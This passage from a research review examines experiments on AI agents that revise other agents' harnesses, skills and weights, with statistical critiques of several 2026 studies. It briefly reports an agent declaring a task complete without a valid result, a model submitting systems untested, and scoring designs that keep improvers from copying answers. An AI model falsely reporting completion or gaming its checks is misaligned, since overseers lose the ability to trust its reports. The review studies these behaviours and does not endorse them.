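Repeated scoring can also confirm a gain. Lehmann and Vahdati retested a harness that had gained 33 points and another that had lost 15, running the original and revised versions three times each. The changes were about +31 and −17. It remained unclear whether a third harness's two-point loss in the first test was real. Repetition also helps when the average hides changes in both directions. Wang and colleagues evaluated sixteen evolved agents repeatedly, and each one gained some tasks it had not covered before and lost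 others that it had. One run before and one after could not establish this, since two runs of an unchanged agent will usually differ on some tasks too.

Best-of-n, which means making $n$ attempts and keeping the best, is a demanding comparison because it can raise scores a lot. On RoboLab, a robotics benchmark, *SEAR* (2026) reports that the best of three full-length sessions without any inherited library scored 17 points above a single session, or 15 when the best was selected using a separate validation score. Three sessions use three times the computation budget of one, so a fair comparison gives the revision process the same total budget. Dividing one session's time into three short attempts uses less computation, but *SEAR* warns that this still does not make the computation equal, because each restart gets a new allowance of submissions and may use a different number of tokens.

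The number of restarts can change which method looks better. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compares methods that use a language model to evolve programs. One of its test problems is the Heilbronn problem, a geometry puzzle about placing points. With one run each, AdaEvolve has a higher expected best score than EvoX, 3.039 to 2.955 (in hundredths). With forty runs each, EvoX leads by 3.523 to 3.498.

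An agent can use a harness revision that works on new tasks without making extra attempts, whereas best-of-n needs several attempts at every task and some way to recognize the best answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) therefore compares independent attempts, repeated correction of one attempt, and harness revision under the same budget, to separate reusable improvements from solutions found while working on the test tasks.

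Withholding the record of attempts tests whether the improver learned anything from it. The spreadsheet instructions that GPT-5.5 wrote without seeing any attempts are an imperfect control, because they were also written without repeated checks on new edits. A better control would keep the number of edits and checks the same and only remove the record or replace it with another agent's failures.

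Almost any improver can look good if the starting harness produces unreadable answers. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the initial agent scored 0.0 at reviewing papers because it did not return its decision in the required format, so part of the later improvement came from learning the format. The underlying model may already have been able to judge papers. Fixing the format before the experiment would leave only the gains that require better judgement. Ursekar and colleagues similarly set aside one of their four benchmarks because its starting harness was a non-working stub, so a gain there would measure building an agent rather than improving one.

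### Transplanting a part

A transplant starts with a system that has been revised over many rounds. The experimenter moves its improver, its task agent, both or neither into a new setting, and uses the unrevised version of any part not moved. Each of the four combinations then gets the same number of rounds to produce better task agents. Zhang and colleagues also froze the improver during these rounds so that it could not gain an advantage by rewriting itself.

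If moving only the improver works as well as moving both, the useful part of what the system learned is in the improver. If moving only the task agent works as well, the earlier rounds mainly produced a better starting point. The two may also work only as a pair, for example because the improver needs a log file that only its own task agent writes. An experimenter who didn't test them together might wrongly conclude that the system had learned nothing transferable.

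This design tests the componential claim directly. The claim also requires that changing the improver not change the task agent's own score, and the experimenter should check this before any revision. The two parts may share tools or memory files even when they have different names in the code, and a shared file can carry task knowledge along with the improver. This knowledge is less useful in a different domain, but some of it, such as advice on calibrating accept-or-reject decisions, could still help with grading.

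Transplanting code can't show where an ability is in a model's weights, because the same model usually runs both parts. It is also poor evidence about whether the predictive claim holds for models in general, because it compares versions of one system.

### Training one ability and measuring both

To test the acquisitional claim, the experimenter measures a model's task score $B$ and its improving score $Q$, trains it to improve other agents, and measures both scores again. The model must work on the same agents throughout. If the trained model revised its own harness in the final test, a higher score might only mean that it had become better at following instructions.

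A second copy of the model should receive the same amount of training on ordinary tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the original model scores 50% on the tasks and its revisions raise other agents' scores by 8 points. After training, the copy that learned to improve agents still scores 50%, but its revisions add 12 points. The copy that practised the tasks scores 58%, and its revisions still add 8 points. Each copy beats the other on one measure, which is a double dissociation. If training on improvement also raised $B$, the comparison would be less clear, because the gain in $Q$ might come from better programming or closer reading of instructions.

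A successful experiment of this kind supports the acquisitional claim. If the learning is stored in the weights, the experiment does not support the componential claim as well. If the learning is stored in a text file or code, the experimenter can follow the experiment with a transplant.

The hardest part is showing that $B$ stayed the same. Failing to detect a change is weak evidence if the test could easily have missed one. If two models each score near 50% on a benchmark of 500 pass-or-fail tasks, and their results are independent, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of about six points. The experimenter should decide beforehand how large a rise would matter and collect enough data to rule it out. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task usually narrows the margin, because they tend to fail on the same difficult ones.

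Measuring $Q$ precisely can be expensive. Lehmann and Vahdati calculate that their 27 independently built harnesses gave them an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of about 6.5 points. Detecting a gain of 3 points with the same reliability would take about 126 harnesses and cost roughly $85,000.

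## Writing improvements and making use of them

A revised harness helps only if the task agent acts on it, so writing a good revision and making use of one may be separate abilities. Lin and colleagues call the ability to write revisions harness-updating and the ability to use them harness-benefit. They measured both and compared them with base capability, a model's score before any revision. Only harness-updating corresponds to the improving score $Q$.

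Six models worked as both improvers and task agents: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. The seventh and smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, worked only as an improver. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues), MCP-Atlas (500 requests that take three to six calls to external tools) and SkillsBench (86 tasks in eleven domains). SkillsBench normally comes with human-written skills, but Lin and colleagues started every agent with an empty skill folder.

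The improver revises the harness after each batch of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified and SkillsBench it can edit only the skills, while on MCP-Atlas it can also change the system prompt and add to a memory file.

With $\Delta(a,i)$ defined as before, the two measures are

$$\Delta_{\text{update}}(i)=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{a\in F}\Delta(a,i)\qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{benefit}}(a)=\max_{i\in E}\Delta(a,i)$$

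The fixed set of anchor agents, $F$, and the fixed set of anchor improvers, $E$, both consist of Opus, Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. An improver's score is the average gain it produces across the three agents, and an agent's score is its largest gain with any of the three improvers.

### Seven improvers with similar gains

These are the average gains of the anchor agents, in percentage points:

| Improver | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
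|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The best and worst improvers differ by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and no model leads on all three. Qwen3-235B ranks first on SWE-bench Verified and last on MCP-Atlas. On SkillsBench, Qwen3.5-9B gains 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Opus. Lin and colleagues conclude that harness-updating is "flat in base capability" and advise developers to spend on the task agent rather than the improver.

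They illustrate this with flink-query, a SkillsBench task about counting events in a log of computing jobs. Without a skill, Opus left out a filter for the events that mark the end of a job and scored 0.67. With a skill from either Qwen3.5-9B or Opus itself, it scored 1.0. Both skills listed the same five steps: select the submission events, select the finish events, count each submission separately, output the job's identifier with its count, and group events into sessions with a ten-minute window. The skills differed only in how to program the sessions.

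The case shows that a small model can find the same missing step as a large one. But only one step was missing, and supplying it earned a perfect score, so neither skill could outscore the other. The skills also fit this task so closely that they probably came from an earlier attempt at it, whereas the main experiment scores each task before the improver is given the record of that task. Over all 86 tasks, Opus passed 22 without skills, 23 with skills from Qwen3.5-9B and 26 with its own.

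### Why equal scores may hide a difference

The predictive claim holds only if models with the same task scores differ in how well they improve procedures. In this experiment the improvers hardly differed, so the result doesn't show that improving a procedure is separate from performing the task. Similarly, if every pupil in a class gets nine out of ten on a spelling test, we can't conclude that spelling is unrelated to reading, because the test may be too easy to tell good spellers from bad ones.

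The choice of anchor agents makes this a real possibility on SWE-bench Verified. Opus and Sonnet start at 74.2% and 73.2%, and no improver raised either by more than 3.6 points. Most of each average gain therefore comes from Qwen3-235B, whose score rose from 20.7% to between 35.0% and 40.0%. Since Qwen3-235B counts for a third of the average, a five-point difference between improvers on it becomes less than two points in the table.

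The scoring probably shrinks the differences further. By the formula, an agent's gain is its score with the final harness minus its score with the original one. But according to the appendix, each task is scored with the harness the agent had when it reached that task. This prevents an improver from raising a task's score by copying its answer. However, the first batch always runs with the original harness, so it adds nothing to any improver's gain. If a harness improved steadily until it was ten points better, the measured gain would be only about five.

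Then there is noise. Lin and colleagues give no error bars. Their appendix mentions five trials per task for SkillsBench, but every published SkillsBench score is a whole number of tasks out of 86, which is what one trial would produce. The lead of Qwen3.5-9B over Opus on that benchmark is 57 passes against 53, out of 258. For a rough estimate of the noise, treat each task as an independent draw, with pass rates of about 30%, 25% and 5% for the three anchor agents. The standard error of an improver's average gain, leaving aside the baseline that all improvers share, is then

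$$\frac{1}{3}\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70+0.25\times0.75+0.05\times0.95}{86}}\approx 2.4\text{ points}$$

Seven equally good improvers would then differ by about 6.5 points from best to worst, on average, and the real ones differed by 3.1. The same calculation gives 3.1 points for SWE-bench Verified, where the real spread was 2.3, and 3.3 for MCP-Atlas, where it was 3.0. The calculation overstates the noise somewhat, because all the improvers faced the same tasks and an agent will pass or fail some of those every time. But it also leaves out the variation in the skills an improver writes from run to run, which would add noise. Still, we would expect results like these from seven equally good improvers, and we could also easily get them if some were a few points better than others.

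The relation to base capability is just as uncertain. Across the six models with known task scores, the correlation between a model's task score and its gain as an improver is about 0.04 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.26 on SkillsBench and 0.58 on MCP-Atlas. Six models are too few to distinguish any of these from zero, or to rule out a strong relationship. Lin and colleagues report no task score for Qwen3.5-9B, the model that features most in their argument. It is the smallest model, but it belongs to a later generation than the other two Qwen models, so it may be stronger than its size suggests.

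The strongest evidence for flatness comes from Qwen3-235B on SWE-bench Verified. This agent had plenty of room to improve, and every improver raised its score by at least 14 points. Opus added 17.3 points and Qwen3.5-9B added 18.1, so small models could apparently write down what the agent needed to learn about as well as large ones. It is unclear how much of the gain depended on evidence from the attempts, because the design has no improver that writes skills without reading them.

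Improvers that write skills may also look alike because they can do little damage, since an agent can ignore a bad skill but not bad control code. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes models that rewrote their own harness after reading 60 run records from five domains, with no check on the edits. Runs with GPT-5.6 Luna grew longer because the agent had lost information it needed, but Luna mistook the extra length for useless repetition and kept cutting the history that the agent could see. Its average score ended 9.23 points below the starting harness. In each model family, the stronger model gained more. Each model was both improver and agent, so these scores mix the two abilities, but Luna's wrong diagnosis was a failure of improving. HarnessOpt-Bench, which keeps the two roles apart, has also produced evidence that improvers differ.

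### Which agents gain most

Lin and colleagues report that weak agents gain little from the improvements, mid-strength agents gain the most, and strong agents gain less. The table gives each agent's starting score and its largest gain across the three anchor improvers. The mean gain across the three, calculated from the same results, is in brackets.

| Task agent | SWE start | SWE gain | MCP start | MCP gain | SkillsBench start | SkillsBench gain |
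|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 4.4 (4.3) | 3.6 | 1.0 (0.2) | 0.0 | 5.8 (4.3) |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 19.3 (17.9) | 25.0 | 4.3 (1.6) | 4.7 | 1.1 (−0.4) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 15.8 (12.7) | 28.0 | 7.0 (4.0) | 0.0 | 7.0 (6.2) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 2.4 (0.3) | 42.4 | 3.6 (0.9) | 5.8 | 15.1 (12.4) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 2.8 (2.7) | 54.0 | 3.2 (2.7) | 24.4 | 3.5 (0.8) |
| Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 2.6 (2.4) | 61.0 | 3.6 (2.5) | 25.6 | 5.8 (4.6) |

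Gains on SWE-bench Verified clearly peak at the mid-strength model, with 19.3 points for Qwen3-235B, compared with 4.4 for the weaker Qwen3-32B and 2.6 for the stronger Opus. The pattern holds if we use means instead of maxima. Opus gains less partly because it has less room to improve, but it also gains a smaller share of that room, about 10% compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Lack of room can't explain Qwen3-32B's small gain, since it could have gained 96 points.

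On MCP-Atlas, the hump depends more on which measure is used. As a share of headroom, the largest gain is 9.7% for GPT-OSS-120B and 9.2% for Opus, so the fall at the top almost disappears. When models are ranked by mean gain, Qwen3-235B drops from second place to fourth.

Haiku's reported benefit on SWE-bench Verified is 2.4 points, but taking the maximum over the three improvers seems to have inflated it. Haiku started at 66.0% and scored 65.0%, 65.4% and 68.4% with the three improvers, so two of them made it slightly worse.

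There's no hump on SkillsBench. Qwen3-32B, the weakest agent on the other two benchmarks, gains 5.8 points, the same as Opus, and Haiku gains 15.1. Lin and colleagues accept that this benchmark is noisier for agents with low starting scores, and 5.8 points is only five tasks. Haiku's gain is harder to attribute to noise. It rose from five passes to a best score of 18, while Qwen3-235B rose from four to five. So two agents with almost the same starting score can differ a lot in how much they benefit.

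These gains also come from a single method of revision. *A-Evolve* (2026), an open-source project for evolving agents, reports that its own algorithms raised Opus 4.6 by 15.2 points on SkillsBench, although from a lower starting score. On SWE-bench Verified it reports a gain of 2.6 points, the same as Lin and colleagues found. Opus may have had little to gain on SWE-bench Verified, but on SkillsBench a better method could probably have gained it much more than 5.8 points.

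### Failing to load a skill and failing to follow it

To find out why weak agents gain so little, Lin and colleagues examined the SkillsBench runs and found two kinds of failure. In an activation failure, the agent never loads the skill into its context. In an adherence failure, it loads the skill but doesn't follow it.

| Task agent | Runs that load a skill | Loaded runs that follow it |
|---|---|---|
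| Qwen3-32B | 25.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.6% | 44.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.4% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.1% | 35.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 95.9% | 73.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 95.7% | 75.7% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that Qwen3-32B loaded and followed a skill in about 4% of its runs and Opus in about 72%. The two failures don't always occur together, since Qwen3-235B loads skills as often as Opus does but follows them less than half as often.

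To judge whether a run had followed its skill, Sonnet 4.6 turned the skill into a short list of instructions and checked the agent's actions against it, with model names hidden. In a separate analysis, a judge scored adherence from 0 to 1 at different stages of a run. Qwen3-32B scored 0.52 just after loading the skill, 0.22 in the middle of the run and 0.13 at the end. At the same stages, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.67, 0.48 and 0.43, and Opus scored 0.89, 0.79 and 0.80. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that weak models lose track of instructions over long tasks. An agent that remembered the instructions but couldn't carry out the later steps would show the same decline.

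In one activation failure, Qwen3-32B picked the right skill for a task called threejs, but it put the loading command in the same message as its analysis and plan. The harness accepted only one command at a time and rejected the message. This was partly a fault in the harness, because a more tolerant parser would have loaded the skill. The improvers couldn't have fixed it because they weren't allowed to edit the tools.

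In the adherence example, the task was to turn essays into an audiobook. The skill gave one method of producing speech and several alternatives in case it failed. Qwen3-32B tried the first method, got an error because a file was missing, and never tried the alternatives. By the tenth turn it had declared the task complete without a valid recording.

The explanation is plausible, but the figures don't quite fit the gains. Opus passed 17.7% of the runs in which it loaded a skill. Even if it had passed every other run, its overall pass rate would be about 21%, yet it scored between 29.1% and 31.4% with the three anchor improvers' harnesses. Sonnet's figures have the same problem. The two sets of numbers must come from different runs or use different standards of success, so we can't tell how much of each agent's gain (or lack of one) the two failures explain.

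Strong models also fail to load relevant skills when there are many to choose from. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, installed the relevant SkillsBench skills for each task and added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. Opus 4.6 opened 81.3% of the relevant skills when there were no irrelevant ones and 30.9% when there were 1,000. The average for three open-weight models fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, but they found 73.9% of the relevant skills when they only had to choose skills from the same long list. So they could recognize the right skills, and failed mostly because they didn't look for them while working on a task. An improver that keeps adding skills could therefore make its earlier ones less useful.

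Loading and following more skills isn't always better, either. Opus solved 62.2% of tasks with the 1,000 extra skills and 64.9% without them, even though it was missing most of the relevant ones. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports a test with only general-purpose skills available. Claude used them in 16% of runs and scored 3.0 points above its no-skills baseline, while Kimi and Qwen scored slightly below theirs. *SkillsBench* (2026) describes cases in which a generic recipe displaced a better approach the agent would have taken by itself. On an exam-scheduling task, this lowered the score by 7.4 points.

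An agent that follows a skill exactly will also follow its mistakes. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) tested three models on inconsistent skills. Haiku failed because it followed the inconsistency in 30% of its runs, compared with 12% for DeepSeek, which recovered about twice as often. Benefiting from a harness therefore requires judging when to depart from it, which the rate of following instructions doesn't measure. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) similarly attributes many failures to agents that applied sound guidance mechanically or missed a condition.

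### Writing for a weaker agent

*Evolving to Match Capabilities* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with Lin and colleagues' paper, tested the agent side on more tasks. It ran seven models on 607 tasks, with and without skills written by people. The skills helped every model a little, but the gains showed no hump or other clear pattern by capability.

They then selected 103 tasks on which skills raised frontier models' scores by at least ten points, and by at least ten points more than weak models' scores. Where frontier models had no room to improve, middling models could meet these thresholds instead. On the selected tasks, skills raised scores by an average of 29.2 points for frontier models and 1.2 for weak ones. The selection guarantees a gap, so its size can't be generalized to other tasks. The selected tasks are more useful for studying why weak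 models fail. In 86% of weak models' failed runs, the agent had broken a requirement stated in the skill. This fits the account of adherence failures, although a comparison with strong models' failed runs would make the evidence more convincing.

The same 103 tasks also test flat updating with weaker agents than the anchors that Lin and colleagues used. Each improver rewrote the skills using the same written guide, without seeing any attempts. The three weak models scored 0.271 on average with skills they had rewritten for themselves, and 0.387 with skills rewritten by Kimi-K3, a much stronger model. Both sets of runs came after the tasks had been selected, so the selection doesn't favour either. Each rewritten skill ran only once per agent, but all three agents scored higher with Kimi-K3's rewrites.

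On tasks where weak agents struggle to use a skill, the choice of writer made a difference of 11.6 points, nearly four times the largest spread in the earlier study. The two results are compatible, because the improvers in the earlier study worked from records of failed attempts, which these writers didn't have. Such records seem to help weak writers in particular. When Yang, Wang and colleagues let the weak models see their own failures and revise over five rounds, the guide helped most of them, which it had not done before.

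## Whether stronger models are better improvers

Lin and colleagues found that seven models of very different strength wrote skills of about equal value. In other experiments, where improvers could rewrite an agent's code and run their own trials, their results differed a great deal. Newer and larger models mostly did better, with some striking exceptions. Most of these experiments didn't measure the models' own task scores, so it is harder to say whether the differences go beyond what those scores would predict.

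*Auto-Enhance*, an early proposal by Brown, Labib and colleagues for measuring the ability, describes a benchmark in which one agent tries to raise other agents' scores on existing tests. The improving agents could fix non-trivial bugs in another agent's harness and make it more resistant to prompt injection, or malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

### HarnessOpt-Bench

Ursekar and colleagues at Scale AI built a much fuller test. The improver receives a small, working but untuned agent and may rewrite nearly all of its code, while the model inside the agent stays the same. The agent for OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, has about 130 lines of code, three tools and a limit of 24 turns.

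The tasks come in three groups. For the first fifth, the improver gets the questions, the results and a record of each attempt. For another two fifths, it gets only the average score. The remaining two fifths stay on a separate server until the improver names its final version. It can run the agent on each of the first two groups only four times, so it has to choose which versions to test. There is no limit on how long it can think.

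Five models took the test, each with a shared coding program called opencode and again with its own developer's program. Including some extra runs, there were 111 scored runs. The table shows each model's normalized gain (the share of headroom gained) with opencode, averaged over two runs.

| Improver | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection) | Terminal-Bench (command-line work) |
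|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Resolution band | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.054 |

The OfficeQA agent started at 34% and reached about 76% with Opus 5's revisions and about 43% with Terra's. That is a gap of 32 points, compared with at most 3.1 points between improvers in the skill-writing experiment. Opus also came first and Terra last on all three benchmarks, whereas no improver in the skill-writing experiment led on all three of its benchmarks.

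The order of the models in the middle is less certain. Ursekar and colleagues calculated the resolution band by scoring the same harness twice, so it covers scoring noise but not variation between searches. Kimi K3's two runs on OfficeQA gained 0.23 and 0.59, a difference of eight times the band. The researchers sort the models into tiers instead of a full ranking, with Opus alone at the top and Terra alone at the bottom.

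An improver's score also depends on the program it works through. Sol gained 0.29 on OfficeQA with opencode and 0.49 with Codex, the coding program from its developer, OpenAI. But Opus did slightly better with opencode than with Anthropic's Claude Code on every benchmark. On average, the gain changed by 0.14 when the model changed and by 0.08 when the program did.

Much of the gain may have come from knowing how a standard agent is built, without learning much from the agent's failures. Ursekar and colleagues put the same OfficeQA model into several existing harnesses without tuning them. It scored 72.7% in opencode, so an improver that copied that design would have gained 0.59, nearly as much as Opus did. On Terminal-Bench, opencode scored 60.7%, well above the roughly 46% that Opus's revisions reached.

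### The missing task scores

Ursekar and colleagues don't report how well the five improvers do the benchmark tasks themselves. If Opus 5 is also the best of the five at answering OfficeQA questions and Terra the worst, a single general ability could explain the whole table. HarnessOpt-Bench therefore shows that models differ in how well they improve agents, but not that this ability is separate from performing the task. Running the starting agents with each of the five models would supply these scores, probably at a small fraction of the cost of the 111 searches, but five models would still be too few for a reliable correlation.

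The closest substitute is a comparison of successive releases. Across five GPT releases, all working through Codex, the gain on OfficeQA rose with each release, from 0.03 to 0.49. Later releases are usually better at tasks too, so we would expect this pattern if the ability to improve procedures grew with general ability. Five Claude Opus releases produced gains between 0.37 and 0.59, but the gains did not consistently rise from one release to the next. A newer model that was better at tasks but worse at improving procedures would be evidence for the predictive claim. The Opus series has too few runs per release, and no task scores, to establish that any of its models fits that description.

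Ursekar and colleagues also measured how broadly the improvers searched. They listed eight things an improver could change, including the prompt, the step limit, how long contexts are handled and how answers are extracted, and counted how many each improver changed. Improvers that changed more of them tended to gain more on every benchmark, with rank correlations from 0.34 to 0.88. But breadth depended heavily on the model. On OfficeQA with opencode, Opus changed all eight in both runs and Terra changed fewer than half on average, so breadth could cause the gains or just be something else that strong models do. Nobody has yet tested whether Terra gains more when told to search more broadly.

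Improvers that spent a larger share of their actions reading the agent's evaluation output tended to achieve smaller gains on all four benchmarks. Improvers asked for the most detailed records only 16 times across all runs. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that the short summaries for each task may have been enough to locate the failures.

### Equal first attempts and unequal searches

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, compared a model's direct attempts with its results as an improver. They tested 15 models, all now old (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the strongest), on eight problems in four groups: finding short routes between cities, writing prompts, discovering equations that fit data, and writing rules for packing items into bins.

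Every model ran in the same evolutionary loop and started from the same set of solutions for each problem. The loop selects two or three of the better solutions, shows them to the model with their scores, and prompts it for a better one. It keeps the best results and repeats this for 30 rounds, usually with ten new candidates per round. A model's zero-shot score is its best score from twelve attempts at the same problem without seeing any earlier solutions.

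Zero-shot scores predicted search results, but only weakly for individual models on individual problems, where they accounted for about 10% of the variance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that direct problem-solving and effectiveness in search are distinct skills. Some comparisons between models support this. Magistral-Small and Mistral-24B-Instruct had similar average zero-shot scores, 44.3 and 42.8 on a scale normalized to 100, but finished the search at 70.4 and 81.6. GPT-4o had the highest zero-shot score, 53.3, but finished at 77.4, behind the much smaller Mistral-24B-Instruct.

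Zero-shot scores predict final scores better when each model's results are averaged across all four groups. The correlation between the two averages, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.88, which corresponds to over three quarters of the variance between models. Prediction for single problems is weak partly because each model had only two runs per problem, and averaging removes much of that noise. Some models also seem to suit certain kinds of problem. Overall, models that were better at first attempts were mostly better at search as well. Mistral-24B is the clearest exception, but it is one model out of 15 and was picked out after the results were known.

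The zero-shot score also measures different things in different problems. In the route problems, the model writes a route in the first test and a better route in the second, so neither test involves revising an agent's procedure. The prompt problems are closer to meta-optimization, because the model writes instructions that GPT-4o-mini then follows to summarize dialogues or simplify text. But the zero-shot score in these problems is for a prompt written without feedback, and no score shows how well the model itself would summarize. The correlation between average zero-shot and final scores on the prompt problems is about 0.37, but with 15 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to strongly positive.

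Zhang and colleagues propose that models with similar zero-shot scores differ as improvers because the good ones are "local refiners". These models make small changes that often beat the solutions they were shown (the "parents"), and their search gradually settles in one promising area. Poor refiners keep producing quite different solutions that seldom help. The researchers measured the share of valid new solutions that beat their parents (the refinement rate) and the average distance between a new solution and its parents (the step size). Larger steps were associated with worse final scores, but step size made almost no difference once the analysis included the refinement rate. Novelty alone didn't predict the final score.

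The refinement rate had the strongest relation to the final score, but this is less informative than it sounds. A search raises its score by finding better solutions, so a model that finds them often will nearly always finish with a high score.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with mixed models is better evidence. They replaced some of a good refiner's proposals with those of a poor refiner that had a similar zero-shot score. The more proposals came from the poor refiner, the worse the search did on routes and packing, although the effect on prompts was weaker and less consistent. This confirms that models with similar zero-shot scores can differ in how useful they are in a search. But as they acknowledge, swapping the model also changes everything else about the proposals, so the experiment doesn't confirm that small steps are the reason.

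### Building a harness for a weaker model

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to build a harness for GPT-5.4-mini on four benchmarks about what characters in stories know, believe and want. Each builder had 195 labelled questions to practise on and could write any mixture of prompts and code. Without a harness, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8%. All 57 harnesses raised that average, but the gains varied widely.

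| Builder | Average score of GPT-5.4-mini with its harnesses |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% |
| Opus 4.7, highest effort | 85.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 81.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 71.3% |
| Opus 4.7, low effort | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, building for itself | 68.1% |
| Codex-5.3 | 67.5% |
| Grok-0.1 | 56.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini gained 19 points from its own harnesses, so an agent can benefit without help from a stronger model. GPT-5.5's harnesses added twice as much. Qian and colleagues report unaided scores on the questions for only two of the builders, 76.1% for Gemini-3.5-flash and 48.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini-3.5-flash also built the better harnesses, but two models are too few to show a relationship.

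The two rows for Opus 4.7 come from the same weights and differ only in how much Opus reasoned while it was building. As effort increased through four levels, the score rose from 71.1% to 79.3%, 80.7% and 85.6%. More reasoning would probably raise Opus's own score on the stories as well, so this isn't evidence that the two abilities are separate. But it does mean that a model's improving score depends on its effort setting.

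The comparison is complicated because many of the best harnesses answered questions with ordinary code instead of calling GPT-5.4-mini. One of GPT-5.5's harnesses handled 99% of the questions this way and scored 90.3%, and one of Opus's handled all of them and scored 87.9%. In runs where Qian and colleagues could trace the answers, the share handled by code had a correlation of 0.72 with the final score. A builder that writes a program to solve the puzzles has largely done the task itself. So part of the difference between these builders may be how well they can solve the puzzles in code, which is closer to task ability than to skill at helping another agent.

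### Stronger teachers that did worse

The clearest exceptions come from *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which started with Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, in a minimal harness. In the Self condition, this agent improved itself, and each new version carried out the next round. In the other conditions, a fixed outside "Teacher", either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, improved the agent. Every improver could change the harness and train the model's weights, and each had ten rounds of up to three hours.

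In three of the seven tasks, the improver received a broad goal but no benchmark scores. These are the results, in per cent, on a benchmark that matched each goal.

| Goal | Benchmark | Start | Self | Sol as Teacher | Astra as Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 65.2 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Tool use | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
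| Knowledge | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 82.0 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 82.0 |

Self came first on all three. Some of its leads were tiny, since it gained only two tasks out of 89 on Terminal-Bench. The Teachers won some comparisons when the improvers could see benchmark scores. Sol raised the agent to 70.0% on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, while Self reached 60.0%. Both Teachers also beat Self on SimpleQA in that setting, where Self scored 65.6%. Qu and colleagues report one run for each combination, so the results are best read as showing no consistent advantage for the stronger models. This is surprising because stronger improvers had a large advantage in HarnessOpt-Bench.

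Qu and colleagues suggest two partial explanations, that Self worked longer and that only Self trained the model's weights. In the runs without benchmark scores, Self used 25 to 29 of its 30 hours, Astra 4 to 7, and Sol a little over one. But Astra made two to four times as many tool calls as Self in each of these runs, so Self's long hours may partly reflect slower work. Self trained the weights in only two of the four runs, and it also beat both Teachers on Terminal-Bench when it had changed only the harness.

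Another possible explanation is that RSI-Env accepts any new version that runs, whether or not it scores better, so nothing stopped harmful changes. In the four runs without benchmark scores, Sol replaced the harness eight to ten times in little more than an hour, and the agent's GPQA score ended 4.6 to 10.7 points lower than it began. Sol may be good at writing harness code and still make the agent worse if it doesn't check whether its changes help. The Teachers also worked through Codex while Self used its own minimal harness, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its tools.

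Similar differences in behaviour appear in Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, where six models tried to improve another small Qwen model on five benchmarks. They could change its training data, its training settings and its harness, with $500 to spend per benchmark. Averaged over the five, they closed these shares of the gap to a perfect score:

| Improver | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
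| Claude Opus 5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 21% |

Meng and colleagues found that the Claude models spent longer than the GPT models diagnosing failures and revising the harness. Each Claude model took 24 to 37 hours in total over its five sessions, compared with 9 to 12 hours for each GPT model. The GPT models also started training sooner and stopped by choice. GPT-6 Sol submitted its systems for two of the benchmarks without completing any tests of them. DeepSeek generated a lot of cheap training data and worked out why its early training had gone wrong. Its final system scored 53.3% on software issues, the highest of the six.

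These figures are even weaker evidence for a ranking than those of HarnessOpt-Bench. Each is based on one run per benchmark, on tasks the improver had practised on. The GPT models all worked through Codex and the others through Claude Code, so we can't tell whether the models or the programs caused the short sessions. Meng and colleagues don't report the improvers' own task scores.

Qwen3.8-27B, which did well in RSI-Env, also tried to improve itself on a set of office, science and finance tasks. It chose a version that looked much better on six tasks, but on all 37 the score fell from 56.7% to 56.3%. We can't conclude much about how well this model improves itself in general from one success and one failure in different settings.

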